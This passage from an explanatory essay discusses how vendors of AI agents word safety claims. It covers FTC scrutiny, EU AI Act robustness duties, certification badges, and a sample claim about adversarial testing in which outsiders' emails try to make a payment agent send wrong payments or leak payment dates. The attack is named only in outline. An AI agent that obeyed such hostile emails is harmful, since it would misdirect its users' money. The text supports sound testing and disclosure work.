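In the United States, an overstated safety claim can draw scrutiny from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency was investigating both companies for possible consumer-protection violations, though an investigation does not establish that either company deceived anyone. The FTC had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. *The FTC is demanding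 Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month.

The FTC has long treated leaving out an important fact as a possible form of deception. A vendor that advertises "no attack succeeded" while knowing about nine leaks takes a bigger legal risk than one that discloses them. Precise claims carry some risk too, because they are easier to prove false. A vendor that says the safeguards were on can't argue that the wording was loose if a log shows they were off.

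Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Synack, which sells adversarial testing, argues in *The EU AI Act Is Not Just a Compliance Deadline* that companies will need such testing to prove they meet these requirements. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Article 15 duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. An agent that pays supplier invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but one that screens job applicants would be.

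### Is the full claim too long to use?

The manufacturer's finished claim is about 250 words long, plus an annex, and a purchasing manager comparing twenty vendors may not read any of it. Full audit reports are far longer. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with an AIUC cofounder and an auditor, mentions one of 100 pages. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, will instead let certified companies show an AIUC-1 "trustmark" in its public registry, so that buyers can judge an agent's trustworthiness more easily.

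A certification badge is useful for making a shortlist because it screens out vendors that have done no testing. It isn't enough to justify letting an agent make payments, because it doesn't show which version was certified or which flaws remain open.

A short claim can keep the most important facts: "In 1,500 attempts, no outsider's email made release 4.2 send a wrong payment of up to £5,000 (95% upper limit 0.52%). It can leak payment dates. This claim is valid to 28 February 2027 unless the setup changes." A writer can decide whether to keep a fact by asking if it would change the permissions a sensible reader would grant. The unfixed leak of payment dates would, and so would Anthropic's browser result. The testers' fee probably wouldn't, so it can stay in the full version.

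If the annex is machine-readable, software can also do some of the checking. The finance system could compare the annex with the agent's actual configuration every morning and send payments back to a clerk when the two differ, so nobody would have to remember which release the testers attacked.

A simple trial could show how much detail buyers need. Researchers could ask three groups of purchasing staff to assess the same set of agents, some with a serious flaw. For each agent, one group would see a badge, another the short claim and the third the full claim. Everyone would then say which actions they would let each agent take alone. If the group with the short claim restricted the flawed agents as often as the group with the full claim, vendors could lead with the short claim and keep the rest for auditors.
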